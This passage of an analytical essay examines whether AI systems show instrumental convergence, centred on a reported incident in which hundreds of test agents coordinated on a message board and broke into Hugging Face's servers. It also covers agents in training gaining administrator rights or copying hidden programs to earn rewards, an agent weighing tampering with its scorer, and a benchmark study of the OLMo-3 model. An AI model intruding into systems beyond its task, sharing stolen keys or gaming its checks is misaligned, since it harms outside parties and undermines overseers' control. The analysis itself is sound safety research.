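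The agents may not have needed that access. Within hours of starting the message board, they had worked out how to produce the correct flag for any task. But they had read a paper about ExploitGym and come to believe that the scorer would check how they had obtained the flag, so hundreds of them broke into a company's servers to get past that check. METR's understanding is that OpenAI hadn't included the check, so an agent could have passed by submitting the flag it already had.

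The agents took far more than they needed, but this doesn't show that they wanted as much as they could get. They badly overestimated the value of the access. A smarter agent might have avoided this mistake, but it would have had the same reason to look for a way round the check if the check had been real.

At least one agent seems to have stopped seeking access to Hugging Face's systems once access no longer looked useful. This agent, which had coordinated much of the earlier work, was pursuing the possibility that those systems were connected to the programs in the test. Other agents looked for a connection on its behalf and found none, and it then seemed to abandon the attack. METR cautions that the agent's transcript ends soon afterwards, so it may have run out of budget. If it did stop because access no longer looked useful, it was treating access as an instrumental goal.

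### Ability and inclination

An AI may be able to take over a server but never try, or it may try and fail. OpenAI ran the test to measure ability, but the break-in also showed what the agents were inclined to do, because they chose a target that nobody had given them.

After the incident, OpenAI measured how often a model broke into systems outside its task during ExploitGym. In preliminary experiments, the rate could fall by a factor of more than 100 when the model ran with the software and standing instructions that OpenAI uses for customers. The instructions can't have removed the model's knowledge of hacking, so the rate presumably fell mostly because the model was less inclined to use it.

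A drop of this size is encouraging, but it might not be enough when a company runs tens of thousands of agents at once, as OpenAI did in July. A single agent found a working key to Hugging Face that month and shared it, which could still have happened if 7 agents had joined the attack instead of 700.

The agents' inclination also depended on how hard their tasks were. OpenAI found that 93 per cent of the tasks discussed on the message board were among the 198, out of 898, that no model has ever solved. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to be discussed there as a solved one. Agents were also more likely to join the board when they reasoned more. Using more compute to run an AI may therefore make it more likely to look for other resources, at least when it is stuck.

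According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), Anthropic and Meta have both said that their models, like OpenAI's, hacked real systems during tests before release.

### Plans and habits

An agent might take a resource because it has worked out that the resource would help, or because training has rewarded similar behaviour. In reinforcement learning, a system tries various actions and becomes more likely to repeat those that led to a reward.

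Arbital describes how training could produce resource-seeking without planning. If programmers give a system more computing power and it starts to do better, training reinforces whatever behaviour coincided with the extra power. The system could come to repeat that behaviour without working out that it is a program that does better on more hardware.

A planner stops collecting a resource when it no longer helps, but an AI that collects it out of habit may continue. The AI that learned to collect keys, for example, went on collecting them when it had more than it needed to open its chests. Arbital similarly argues that natural selection made humans curious because curiosity led our ancestors to learn useful things, and that we therefore enjoy learning useless things too. If training gave an AI a comparable liking for computing power, it would want computing power for its own sake, so a bounded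 goal might not stop it from acquiring more.

OpenAI found that training had rewarded some of its models for getting access they weren't supposed to have. In one task, an agent had to publish a post with a particular timestamp on a mock social media site that offered no way to set one. The agent gained administrator rights on its machine, changed the time and received a reward. Another agent, which had to recreate a hidden program, got into the place where the original was stored, copied it and was also rewarded. This kind of probing became more common during one of the training runs behind the research model that led the attack.

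The agents in July could also plan. One considered interfering with the scorer, estimated that this would help in less than 5 per cent of cases and might ruin its own result in more than 20 per cent, and decided against it. The pi AI makes the same sort of calculation before stealing a server. Training may have given the agents a general tendency to look for more access, and they may then have planned how to get it.

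Nobody outside OpenAI has confirmed what part training played, because METR's investigation did not cover it. The Decoder, an AI news site, reports that METR wants inquiries into such incidents to examine whether particular training runs reinforced the behaviour and whether the developer's planned fixes would address the cause.

### Reinforcement that had the opposite effect

Reinforcement learning doesn't always make a system more likely to do these things. In *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR*, Alparslan, Tanwisuth and Petterson (2026) tested OLMo-3-7B-Think, an open model, at 16 points in its training. They used InstrumentalEval, a benchmark of 76 written tasks that He and colleagues introduced in 2025. In each task, the model describes what it would do in an imaginary situation, and a second model judges whether the answer shows behaviour such as evading shutdown, hacking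 or deception. None of the benchmark's six categories of behaviour is specifically about acquiring resources, though one covers a model running copies of itself, which is the closest.

After training on example answers, the model showed such behaviour in 19 of the 76 tasks. This rose to 29 after training on which of two answers people or other models preferred. The developers then used reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program could check, such as maths problems. The number reached 35 early in this stage but had fallen to 9 by the end. A larger model in the same family showed the behaviour in 27 tasks before the last two stages and in 17 after them.

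Alparslan and colleagues suggest that rewarding a model for correct maths or code gives it little reason to seek resources or protect itself. In OpenAI's training, some agents received rewards after using tools to gain unauthorised access. The two results are compatible if the outcome depends on which behaviour the reward encourages. But the comparison is loose, because OpenAI measured what agents did, while Alparslan and colleagues' benchmark measures what a model writes.

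The benchmark results are also uncertain. A second judge agreed with the first on only 69 per cent of answers on average, and on 55 per cent at the peak. Some prompts come close to inviting the behaviour. In one, the AI is organising a climate conference that sceptics might disrupt, and it is asked to include steps that people might not notice. Alparslan and colleagues found that harmful wording didn't explain the fall, at least in the simple form they could test for. They also limited answers to 1,024 tokens, so if the later versions reasoned at greater length, some of their answers may have been cut off before they described a plan.

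### Early convergence or unusual circumstances

| Case | What the system acquired | Closest reading | Did the task call for it? | More than the task needed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROME | Use of training chips, perhaps money | Control, if it wanted the money | No | Yes |
| Hugging Face break-in | Access keys, private data, use of servers | Control | Hacking, but not of this target | Yes, apparently through a mistake |
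| Mock social media post | Administrator rights on its machine | Control | The result, but not the method | Perhaps not, since the site offered no other way |
| OLMo-3 benchmark | Nothing, only written answers | Running, in the tasks about copies | Some prompts invited it | Does not apply |

Of these cases, the Hugging Face break-in best supports the view that AI systems show early signs of instrumental convergence. METR describes agents with many different target programs working together to get wider internet access, which could help with several ways of cheating. Some agents also came up with the same ideas independently. The agent that started the main message board didn't know that others had started one about five hours earlier.

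OpenAI blames a rare combination of impossible tasks, persistent models and messages that drew other agents away from their work. This explains why the break-in happened when it did, but it doesn't rule out convergence. If an agent is determined to complete a task that is impossible with the resources it has, it has a reason to look for more. A superintelligence would also face problems it couldn't solve with the resources it was given.

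The harder problem for the convergence reading is that these agents all had much the same goal, while the thesis is about agents with very different final goals. They were all trying to pass the same test, they were copies of two models from the same company, and they read each other's messages. A better experiment would give separately trained systems unrelated goals and the same opportunity to take resources, and count how many took it.

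The incident does give good evidence for step 4, that an agent can see how a resource would help and act on it. The agents in July searched for access, shared it and planned how to use it. They were poor at judging whether they needed it, and a superintelligence would presumably judge better. It might skip a pointless break-in, but it would also be more likely to succeed at one that served its goal.

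None of these cases shows an AI trying to acquire resources without limit or taking compute to train a successor. They also don't show where the Hugging Face agents would have stopped. Many of their runs ended at the same moment on 12 July, for reasons METR couldn't determine, and Hugging Face shut out the rest the next day.
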